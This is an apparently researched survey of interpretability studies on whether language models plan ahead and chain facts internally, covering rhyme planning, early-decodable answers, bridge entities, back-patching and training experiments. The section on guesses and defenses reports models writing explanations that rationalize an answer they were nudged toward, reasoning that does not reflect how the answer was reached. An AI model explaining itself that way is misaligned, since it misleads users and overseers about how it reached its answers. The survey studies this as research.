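Rhyming verse lets researchers detect when a model has selected a word in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they injected a word of their choice in 25 poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

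A model could also rhyme by improvising, picking a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents the future word at an earlier point and that representation influences the words leading up to it.

Replications in open models have reached different conclusions about how common planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe planning as universal. They added a vector to the model's internal state at the end of the first line to push it from one rhyme towards another. Without the vector, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

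Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a narrower conclusion. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. When they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line and did not use the rhyme information at the line break.

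This matters for Maar and colleagues' result, because in most of their models the push worked only at that last word. If a model looks back at "wing" whenever it has to produce a rhyme, changing its state at that word is a lot like changing the word in the prompt. Their better evidence comes from a test in which they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill the gap. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had been leading up to it.

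Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same effect in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and mostly did not find it. Pushing the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of 60%. But the words the models then wrote before the rhyme made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. They kept pushing the models towards the new rhyme during this comparison, which could have hidden a small effect.

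Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an", and suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. The smallest models always wrote "a". This is a small case of text that requires a conclusion early, and it is so common that getting it right lowers the loss across a lot of text. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model with limited capacity may therefore learn to plan for articles but not for couplets.

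The poems show that a network can choose an endpoint and then write towards it, although finding a word that rhymes with "grab it" takes very little reasoning. This ability is as useful for defending a guess as for presenting a derivation. One reader, commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its work, said that a model does the same thing with arithmetic when it picks a number first and then finds steps that reach it.

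### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasoning, a probe might find that answer in the model's internal state before the reasoning begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". It averages the model's internal states on questions that the model goes on to answer "yes" and subtracts the average for those it answers "no". The difference is a direction, and the paper checks how closely the state on a new question lines up with it. The paper also uses such directions to steer the model's answer.

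When a probe can read an answer this early, the model may have derived it, but it could equally be leaning toward it because of some cue in the question. With only two possible answers, a modest leaning is enough for a probe to beat chance. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns against treating a readable answer as a decision. It also describes two findings that seem to conflict. One group could read the final answer to easy multiple-choice questions early in the written reasoning, while another found that precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end. The findings are consistent if models recall the easy answers and have to compute the precise ones.

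When a network has to answer without written steps, training can lead it to compute the answer gradually across its layers. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) followed small transformers through training and tried to read the final answer at every layer. In models trained to answer directly, the answer was unreadable in the early layers, emerged through the middle ones and was clearest near the output. In models that wrote their steps first, it was readable at every layer, because they had already done most of the computation in those steps.

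Existing models can sometimes finish a computation they would not have started. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took internal states from a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the same model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. On average, 17% of the states produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of those states may already have contained the answer, while others may have supplied an intermediate result that the direct run had failed to compute.

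### Derivation, or a guess and a defense

In answer-first text, the better a model can guess the answer, the less it gains from deriving it. If a court dismisses 80% of appeals, a model that always gives "dismissed" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 nats on the outcome, so perfect legal reasoning could reduce the loss by at most 0.50 nats. On the tram puzzle, a derivation can reduce it by up to 2.08 nats.

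As the path-star models show, a network may not learn to derive an answer even when doing so would greatly improve its predictions. It also needs a way to learn the steps. A model that has seen many tram puzzles with the working first already knows the single moves, and training on puzzles with the answer first then rewards it for combining them internally. Short puzzles also help, because a network that can manage two moves has less to learn when it meets three. The whole chain must also fit within the network's layers. Under these conditions, answer-first text does push the model towards derivation, and may do so more strongly than working-first text, which lets the model rely on the written steps.

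Without the steps that lead to an answer, a model learns how often each answer occurs and which cues narrow the choice. It also learns how to continue after an answer is given. In the training text, that answer is nearly always right and is followed by an argument for it, so the model gets a lot of practice supporting stated answers and very little discovering that they are wrong. Corrections and forum disputes provide some practice at finding errors, but they are a small part of what people write.

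The effect appears when the model generates its own text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that a model is trained on correct earlier tokens but in use has to continue from its own, so one bad choice can lead to a series of errors. In a clear example, the path-star models took a wrong first step and then followed a valid chain of links to the wrong goal. When a model writes in ordinary language, the result looks like rationalization. Maar and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged towards a wrong answer frequently wrote explanations that defended it. The models wrote these explanations before giving their answers, so asking for the reasoning first does not rule out that a model guessed the answer before it began to explain.

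Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan. Teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a". When the model has to continue from its own words, a bad first choice can spoil the rest of the text, and training can penalize the whole result.

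## How a network chains facts internally

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a person would recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop question, meaning that it needs two facts and the answer to the first is the subject of the second. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the unnamed link between the two facts. A model that answers immediately has to produce "Yoko" without first writing "John Lennon". If it goes through Lennon internally, the missing step is a single name, which researchers can look for inside the network and try to replace.

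### From "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono"

A transformer keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers, for each token it has read. In each layer, attention updates each state with information from the states of earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then updates each state separately, often adding facts the network learned in training. Information moves only forward through the text, so a later word such as "is" cannot affect the state at an earlier word such as "Imagine".

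In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six open models process questions like this one. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped the Lennon question if a model also answered "Yoko Ono" when given "The spouse of Imagine is", which leaves out the word "performer".

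The researchers used a technique called Patchscopes to find where a name appears. They recorded the state at "Imagine" after a given layer, then ran the model on a different prompt. This prompt listed names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ended in a placeholder, whose state they overwrote with the recorded one. If the model continued with "John Lennon", the recorded state held enough information to produce that name. Copying a state from one run into another is called patching.

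In Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the bridge entity first became readable at the song title around layer 9, on average over questions the model got right. Information about that entity began to reach the final word, "is", around layer 13. The researchers detected this partly by stopping the final word's state from drawing on the title's state for seven layers at a time and checking whether the answer changed. The answer became readable at the final word around layer 16.

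Patchscopes found the bridge at the title in only 56% of these correctly answered questions. The model may still have used the bridge in the other 44%, because Patchscopes also failed to find the answer at the final word in 27% of cases, even though the model went on to give that answer.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) is mainly about how training produces such a pathway or fails to, but it also describes a similar split between earlier and later layers. In the network it examines, the bridge is readable by layer 5, and the answer becomes more probable only in later layers.

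### How often both hops appear

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, measured the two hops separately on 45,595 questions of 52 types, using three sizes of Llama 2. They read internal states with the logit lens, which treats the state at an intermediate layer as if it came from the last one:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the state, norm rescales it, W is the matrix that normally turns the final state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Yang and colleagues used the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name to measure how strongly the model recalls that entity.

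One question asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the bridge is the singer, Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they checked whether the recall score for Stevie Wonder was higher when the sentence named "Superstition" than when it named another song, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of questions in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. To test the second hop, they shifted the model's internal state to raise the recall score and checked whether its predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did for 64% of questions in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so the larger model recalled the bridge more often but was no better at using it.

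The baseline for these figures is 50%, because a score that moved at random would rise half the time. A model that recalled the bridge on only 42% of questions, with the score moving at random on the rest, would reach 71%.

In the smallest model, both signs appeared for 46% of questions, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated signs with rates of 71% and 64% would both appear about 45% of the time, so the model was hardly more likely to use the bridge on questions where it recalled it than on the others.

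The average combines very different results for different types of question. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types showed both signs in more than 64% of cases. (The paper's summary gives this as 80%, but its results section uses a threshold of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.) Questions about the national anthem of the country led by a named president gave some of the strongest results. Yang and colleagues expect their figures to be a lower bound, since they intervened at a single layer and other pathways may exist.

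### When the bridge forms too late

Models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. Biran and colleagues collected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly when asked separately. In 41 to 78% of these failures, depending on the model, the bridge (the answer to the first hop) could still be read from the model's activations at the subject, so forming the bridge isn't enough to produce the right answer.

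The order of the layers may be the problem. A person can search the same memory twice, first for the performer, Lennon, and then for his wife. A transformer runs each layer only once per token. If the layers that can retrieve Lennon's wife come early, and information about Lennon reaches the final word only in later layers, the model cannot retrieve the fact.

To test this, they copied a state from a later layer into an earlier layer in a second run of the same question. This "back-patching" lets the early layers process information that arrived after they had run. The table shows the results for back-patching at the subject, such as "Imagine".

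| Model (number of layers) | Average layer where the bridge is first readable, right answers | Same, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

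Back-patching corrected many answers, which is good evidence that the models had the necessary facts and that some of the failures came from where in the network the computation happened. The percentages are generous, however, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 combinations. They say the method isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some combinations work and nobody knows in advance which.

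The evidence that the bridge itself forms late is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later in the failures than in the successes, but the delay was large relative to the model's depth only in Llama 3 8B. In Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures, yet back-patching corrected a larger share of them than in any other model. The delay may often arise after the bridge has formed, as its information moves to the final word and triggers the second lookup.

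### Swapping Texas for California

As with any probe, researchers may be able to read the bridge even if the network doesn't use it to produce the answer. "Yoko Ono" could come from a direct association with the song title, so researchers have to change the bridge to find out whether the answer depends on it.

The Gemma experiment described at the start, which swapped Texas for California, repeated one that Lindsey and colleagues had done on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built a simplified stand-in for the model from 30 million features, many of which become active for a recognizable concept, and traced which features activated which others. In the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favor naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital features together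 raised the score of "Austin".

The stand-in only approximates the model, so they tested the account by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, but largely didn't affect the features for naming a capital. Suppressing those features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they swapped in the California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as Gemma later did.

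This shows that the model can work out the capital from whichever state it represents internally. It shows less about how much the model relies on that route when nobody intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, and a strong enough injection of "California" could outweigh that shortcut even if it normally matters a good deal. Some replacements that were not US states needed a stronger injection. The Dallas sentence is also an example they selected from their successes, and their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

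The pathway also appears in Llama 3.1 8B. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the same sentence through that model using its own neurons instead of a stand-in. An automatic search found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those in Claude, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers also changed the activity of a single neuron that favors naming a capital. This switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of their 50 questions.

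A swap can also change the answer without producing the one that the new bridge implies. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports an example from a model that answers questions about images. When the researchers replaced Denmark with Jamaica as the bridge in a question about an airport code, the answer changed from CPH (Copenhagen) to SIN (Singapore) instead of KIN (Kingston, Jamaica). So the answer depended on the country, but the swap either failed to install Jamaica properly or disturbed the later steps. The researchers could control the answer better when they also changed the next intermediate step.

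The timing of a swap also matters. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested a model trained to take several internal steps, without writing any text, before it answers. The study swapped internal states between pairs of problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results. This gave the other problem's answer in 90% of cases when done at the start, but in only 0.5% by the fifth internal step, because the model no longer relied on the intermediate result by then. A swap may therefore fail because it came too late or in the wrong place, even though the model did take the step.

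### When no bridge appears

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate results in 18 kinds of two-step task, mostly in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. One task is to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". Another is to give the birth year of a film's director, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. The model was given ten example inputs with their answers and had to infer the task from them.

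Khandelwal and Pavlick considered only cases in which the model got both steps and the combined task right. With the logit lens, the English opposite was clearly readable before its Spanish translation, but the director was not readable at any layer before the year of birth. They call the first pattern compositional processing and the second direct processing. Most cases clearly fit one or the other. In 82% of cases, the intermediate word either ranked first or second among all tokens at some layer or never made the top ten.

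The kind of processing was related to how the model represents words. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed vector to the representation of any input in a task brings it close to the representation of the right answer. The better a single vector worked, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result. If one step in this space is enough to reach the answer, a second is less necessary. How well the single vector worked accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks, but only 30% when they read the states with a version of Patchscopes.

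The network might still have represented the missing director in a form that the logit lens can't detect. The lens checks for the first token of a name in the format the model uses for output, but a network can represent a person in other ways.

Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore also tried patching. They took a state from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of a different word into German, and inserted it into the Spanish task. In the cases with a readable intermediate word, the score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on average. The score of the Spanish word for the new opposite rose by only 0.20, and that of its German translation by 0.24. The inserted state carried the new opposite, but it removed the old answer much more effectively than it produced the right new one. The effects were smaller in the cases classed as direct, which supports the distinction between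 the two kinds.

Accuracy on a task was only weakly related to whether an intermediate result was visible inside the network, so direct processing was not a sign of failure. The intermediate result was often visible even when the model answered wrongly. A direct link could be a learned skill that merges the steps into one, or a shortcut for guessing the answer. Telling these apart would require testing the model on new combinations, which Khandelwal and Pavlick did not do.

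Their results also don't show how common direct processing is in ordinary text. They left the names of the steps out of the prompt because a phrase like "the spouse of the performer of" might lead the model to take the steps one at a time. Biran's and Yang's questions all contained such phrases.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a network works through a chain one fact at a time, each bridge should become readable before the answer that depends on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used Patchscopes to test this on questions of up to four hops that the model answered correctly. Among the questions where both the first bridge and the final answer were readable at some point in Llama 3 8B, the answer was readable at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

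Biran's data show a similar pattern. In several of the models, the answer became readable at the final word slightly before the bridge did, on average. This need not contradict their account, since the bridge had formed much earlier, at the subject. The network could also start both lookups at "Imagine", before the final word, because it has already processed "the spouse of the performer of" by then.

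The inversion that Liu and colleagues report is harder to explain this way, because it compares the answer with the earliest bridge. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge at layer 5.6. The inversion did not occur in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, where the first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

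Some of the early answers may also be lucky guesses. When Patchscopes reads a state from an early layer, the model tends to produce well-known names such as countries and cities, which can match the right answer by chance. After Liu and colleagues filtered out the 90% of outputs least related to the question, the gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. A second filter, applied to each question separately, left a gap of 0.8 layers. A model can also make a reasonable guess from the question alone, such as "English" for a country's official language, before it has identified the country.

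The order can depend on the decoding tool as well. Patchscopes passes the recorded state through further layers of the model, and those layers could complete a lookup that the original run had not yet made. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final output, tends to skip the intermediate results and go straight to the answer. It proposes the Jacobian lens instead, which adds a matrix J to the formula for the logit lens:

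p = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J estimates how a small change at that layer affects what the model writes now or later, averaged over many texts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at one layer, "seven" at a later one, and the rest of the word at the end of the network. This is the expected order, though the problem was very easy. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer of the smallest GPT-2.

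Liu and colleagues explain their results by treating the probability of the answer as a sum over several paths through the network, like the earlier sum over an author's possible lines of thought. In one path, the model goes through the bridges in order, and in another, it recalls the answer directly from the wording of the question. On this view, the sequence that Biran and colleagues found is just the most probable path. Back-patching might then work by strengthening the early recall of the answer, rather than by giving the model a second chance at a late lookup, and the back-patching results fit both explanations.

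To compare the paths, Liu and colleagues replaced individual states with states from a run in which they had added noise to the subject, then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few words of the question did more harm than replacing states at the subject, especially on longer chains, which suggests that direct recall mattered a great deal. In Llama 3 8B, replacing states at the subject did much more harm. So although the answer was often readable early in Llama 3, the model seems to have depended mainly on what it computed at the subject.

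## When training produces internal chaining

Each layer runs only once per token, so a network can store both facts in the "Imagine" question and still fail to combine them. If only the early layers store the fact about Lennon's wife, those layers have already run by the time the network identifies Lennon, so it can't retrieve the fact. The later layers need their own copy.

### Two copies of each fact

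*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) compares three ways a network could answer questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" With 1,000 people and 17 relations each, such as mother and boss, there are 17,000 facts and 289,000 possible two-hop questions.

| Method | Formula | Items to store | When a new combination works |
|---|---|---|---|
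| Memorize every answer | h(person, r₁, r₂) | 289,000 | Never |
| Keep two copies of the facts | f₂(f₁(person, r₁), r₂) | 34,000 | If training used the first fact as a first step and the second fact as a second step |
| Use one copy twice | f(f(person, r₁), r₂) | 17,000 | If the network knows both facts |

An ordinary transformer can use the last method only if it writes down the bridge entity.

To find out which method networks learn, Johnston and colleagues trained small models on facts about invented people and estimated how much information each model had stored. Earlier work had found that transformers hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If that figure applied here, the models that answered directly fit the two-copy method best, while those that wrote out the bridge seemed to need only one copy. The estimate is rough, since these models reached only about 1.6 bits per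 parameter on single facts.

Their tests on new combinations are more convincing. Models that answered directly got unseen questions right if training had used each fact in the position where the question needed it. Otherwise they failed, even though they had seen every fact on its own. Probes could barely detect the bridge in any of these models, including those that generalized, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network isn't chaining.

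### How many hops fit in the layers

If a network must finish each hop before starting the next, its number of layers should limit the number of hops. But when the facts are in the prompt, it can use a faster method that doesn't work through the hops one at a time.

Suppose a prompt lists nine employees from the top down: Ben reports to Ana, Cal to Ben, Dee to Cal, Eli to Dee, Fay to Eli, Gus to Fay, Hal to Gus and Ida to Hal. Who is eight levels above Ida? Going up one level at a time takes eight lookups. But a transformer processes all the entries in parallel, so each entry can first find its own manager and then copy what the manager's entry has found:

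- After the first lookup, Ida's entry points to Hal, one level up.
- Hal's entry points to Gus, so Ida's entry can now point to Gus, two levels up.
- By then Gus's entry points to Eli, so Ida's can jump to Eli, four levels up.
- Eli's entry now points to Ana, which takes Ida's entry all eight levels.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that this doubling trick works for a similar task on strings of letters. A transformer can follow k hops with

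L = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two layers find the first link, and each further layer doubles the distance. Eight hops need five layers and sixteen need six. For six hops, the network combines a jump of four with a jump of two. Assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, they also proved that networks of limited width can't do much better, because the depth has to grow at least in proportion to log k.

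Trained networks also learned this method. They could follow up to four hops with four layers, eight with five, and sixteen with six. Their attention patterns resembled the construction in the proof. This is consistent with the limit on successive operations described earlier, because a network following eight hops does most of the eight lookups in parallel.

Doubling requires an entry for every person in the chain, where the network can keep the longer jumps. A question about facts stored in the weights names only the first person, so there are no such entries for the people in between. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, argue that the depth must then grow in proportion to k itself. Their theorem gives

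L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits of precision, d the width of the network's internal state, and H the number of attention heads per layer. It assumes that the person named in the question doesn't affect where the network directs its attention, and it covers the worst case over possible sets of relations.

The bound is very loose at realistic sizes. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 heads, so at 16 bits of precision the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem would then require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. Yao and colleagues' experiments are more informative about short chains. They trained GPT-2-style networks of different depths on facts about invented people and tested them on new questions:

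| Question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The networks needed about one more layer per hop to get above 90%. Large language models have dozens of layers, so depth alone is unlikely to explain why they fail on two-hop questions.

### Chaining long after memorization

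A network with enough layers still has to learn to chain. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data also included two-hop combinations of facts from a group that made up 95% of the total. The network saw the other 5% only as single facts.

The model fit the training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point its accuracy on new combinations of facts from the larger group had never exceeded 9.2%. With further training on the same examples, this accuracy slowly approached 100%, taking about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data. Researchers call such delayed generalization grokking. On combinations of the remaining facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

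Wang and colleagues explain both results by how much the network has to store. Memorizing the training data means storing 40,000 facts and about 274,000 combinations, while chaining requires at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Their training method penalized large weights, which favors the more compact solution in the long run, and a stronger penalty made the switch from memorizing to chaining happen sooner. But a second copy of a fact only helps with the training data if some training example uses that fact as a second step, so the network never makes second copies of the other facts.

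The number of combinations per fact mattered more than the total amount of data. With 7.2 combinations per fact, the network needed the long training described above. With 18, it got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping that ratio fixed made no such difference.

This network already predicted its training examples almost perfectly when it began to chain, so chaining could hardly lower its loss. But if a large language model trains on much of its text only once or a few times, it can't have memorized the combinations that are new to it, so chaining should lower its loss directly.

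Limited capacity can keep a model from ever switching from memorizing answers to chaining facts. In one of Johnston and colleagues' experiments, each person had only four relations, and the training data contained ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. As a result, learning one two-hop answer lowered the total loss 2.5 times as much as learning one fact. The small models used up their capacity memorizing two-hop answers and hardly learned the facts, although chaining would have given them a lower loss.

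Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age. Neither lookup depends on the other, so a network can do both in the same layers, with one copy of each fact, and then compare the results. The networks again generalized late, but this time they also succeeded with facts that the training data had never used in a comparison.

### The second position is the harder one

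Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a network without using selected facts as second steps. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts as second steps, even when training had used them as first steps. However, a fact that had appeared only on its own in training eventually worked as a first step, provided that training had used the other fact as a second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found the same asymmetry, but Johnston and colleagues' models failed in both cases, and it isn't clear why.

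The asymmetry makes sense given how a network learns a single fact. When it completes "Lennon's wife is", the lower layers can already retrieve "Yoko Ono", so the upper layers only have to pass the name to the output. Learning this fact therefore doesn't train the upper layers to start from an internal representation of Lennon and find his wife.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* supports this account with an intervention. After ordinary training, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presenting each one as internal states rather than words. Accuracy on the combinations that had failed rose substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions. Reusing the same layers for both hops also raised accuracy, to 97% when only the second fact was absent from the combinations seen in training and 84% when both were.

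### Longer chains need many more examples

Yao and colleagues also measured how much training data longer chains require. In their larger dataset, 500 invented people had 20 relations each, and the questions started from 100 of those people. The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy on new questions.

| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
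| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16 million |
| Training questions needed | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Share of possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

With half as many four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6.3%. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but they tested only three chain lengths and widely spaced training sizes, with never fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions. The increase is still very large, and it also appeared in a smaller dataset and in networks of up to about 770 million parameters.

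The model needed so many questions mainly because there were so many ways to combine relations. When every four-hop question began with the same two relations, 20,000 questions were enough. Training first on 132,000 shorter questions also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped only modestly. This is a problem for ordinary pretraining if its text isn't ordered by difficulty.

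### Teaching new facts to existing models

The networks discussed so far were trained from scratch. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, instead trained existing language models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They phrased each question and answer in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and with the steps written out. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts.

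The models learned the facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy on the 243 unseen combinations was no better than chance. The two models whose loss the researchers could measure gave the correct city about the same probability as a city from another question chosen at random.

The order of the layers does not seem to be the only obstacle. If it were, about half the pairs should have ended up in a workable order by chance. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the facts about marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the facts about birthplaces into the layers above, but the model still failed to chain them. They also rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally, which worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

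Direct accuracy rose above chance when the two facts appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. The training-document result is ambiguous, because a model can learn a direct association between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions both.

### A remedy that may create a shortcut

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model retrieves the bridge entity in a form it can't use to look up the second fact. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to process "Hay" as an input. Nothing in this training requires the two internal representations of "Hay" to match.

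Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested a simple remedy on networks trained from scratch. They added examples in which the network reads the name of a bridge entity and has to repeat it, so "Hay" leads to "Hay". With these examples, networks could answer two-hop questions even though the training data contained none. Accuracy was close to 100% when each person had only one possible first relation, and it fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine.

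However, the remedy also worked in a one-layer model that cannot perform an intermediate step. Each word in the input adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible answer, regardless of the other words. "Russ" has to raise the score of "Hay", and "Hay" has to raise the scores of both "Hay" and "Showing". Training favors solutions that reuse the same pattern of scores, so "Russ" also raises the score of "Showing". The word for the second relation then adds more to the scores of cities than to those of people, which gives "Showing" the highest score.

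Lin and colleagues call this direct association a shortcut. It works well when each person leads to only one city, but much less well when nine relations lead from the same person to nine different answers. GPT-2's accuracy fell in a similar way, which suggests that it relied on a similar shortcut, though deeper networks could also fail for other reasons. A correct answer to a new combination, one of the tests described at the start, therefore doesn't prove that the network derived the answer.

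### From invented facts to familiar ones

Balesni and colleagues warn against generalizing from the failures in their experiments. Fine-tuning on about 1,400 invented facts is very different from pretraining, where a fact may appear many times and in many contexts. Each of their bridge entities appeared in two facts and at most one combination, which may have been too little for training to favor chaining. They also warn against generalizing from successes on real facts, since a model may answer a two-hop question correctly because it has seen the answer or because both facts appeared in the same document.

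One of their experiments avoids both problems. They taught Llama 3 8B only an invented first fact, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and relied on pretraining for the second, such as who created that language. Pretraining could not have linked the fictional person to the creator. Averaged over 63 kinds of question, the model answered about 20% correctly without writing any reasoning first, well above chance. It knew only about 65% of the second facts, so it combined the two in perhaps three out of ten cases where it could have. This is strong evidence that an ordinary pretrained model can chain facts internally, though unreliably. The result fits the finding that facts are harder to use as the second step than as the first. The invented fact only had to serve as a first step, and the model may well have used the real fact as a second step during pretraining.

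The failures also occur with facts learned in pretraining. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the pretraining text also included two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For the other group, it included only single facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about part of the first group. With the best mix of texts, GPT-2 answered 76% of two-hop questions about the rest of that group but only 1% about the second group, although it recalled 82% of the single facts about the second group.

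The 76% may overstate how much the model chained. Pretraining had included two-step statements about the same people, so the model could have recalled some of the answers, and accuracy on three-hop questions was only 1%. Statements that named the friend didn't help on their own, leaving two-hop accuracy at 2%, while those that left the friend out raised it to 54% in ordinary sentences and 71% in a structured format. In this experiment, text that skipped the intermediate step was better training for direct answers than text that spelled it out, whether the model learned to chain or just remembered the results.

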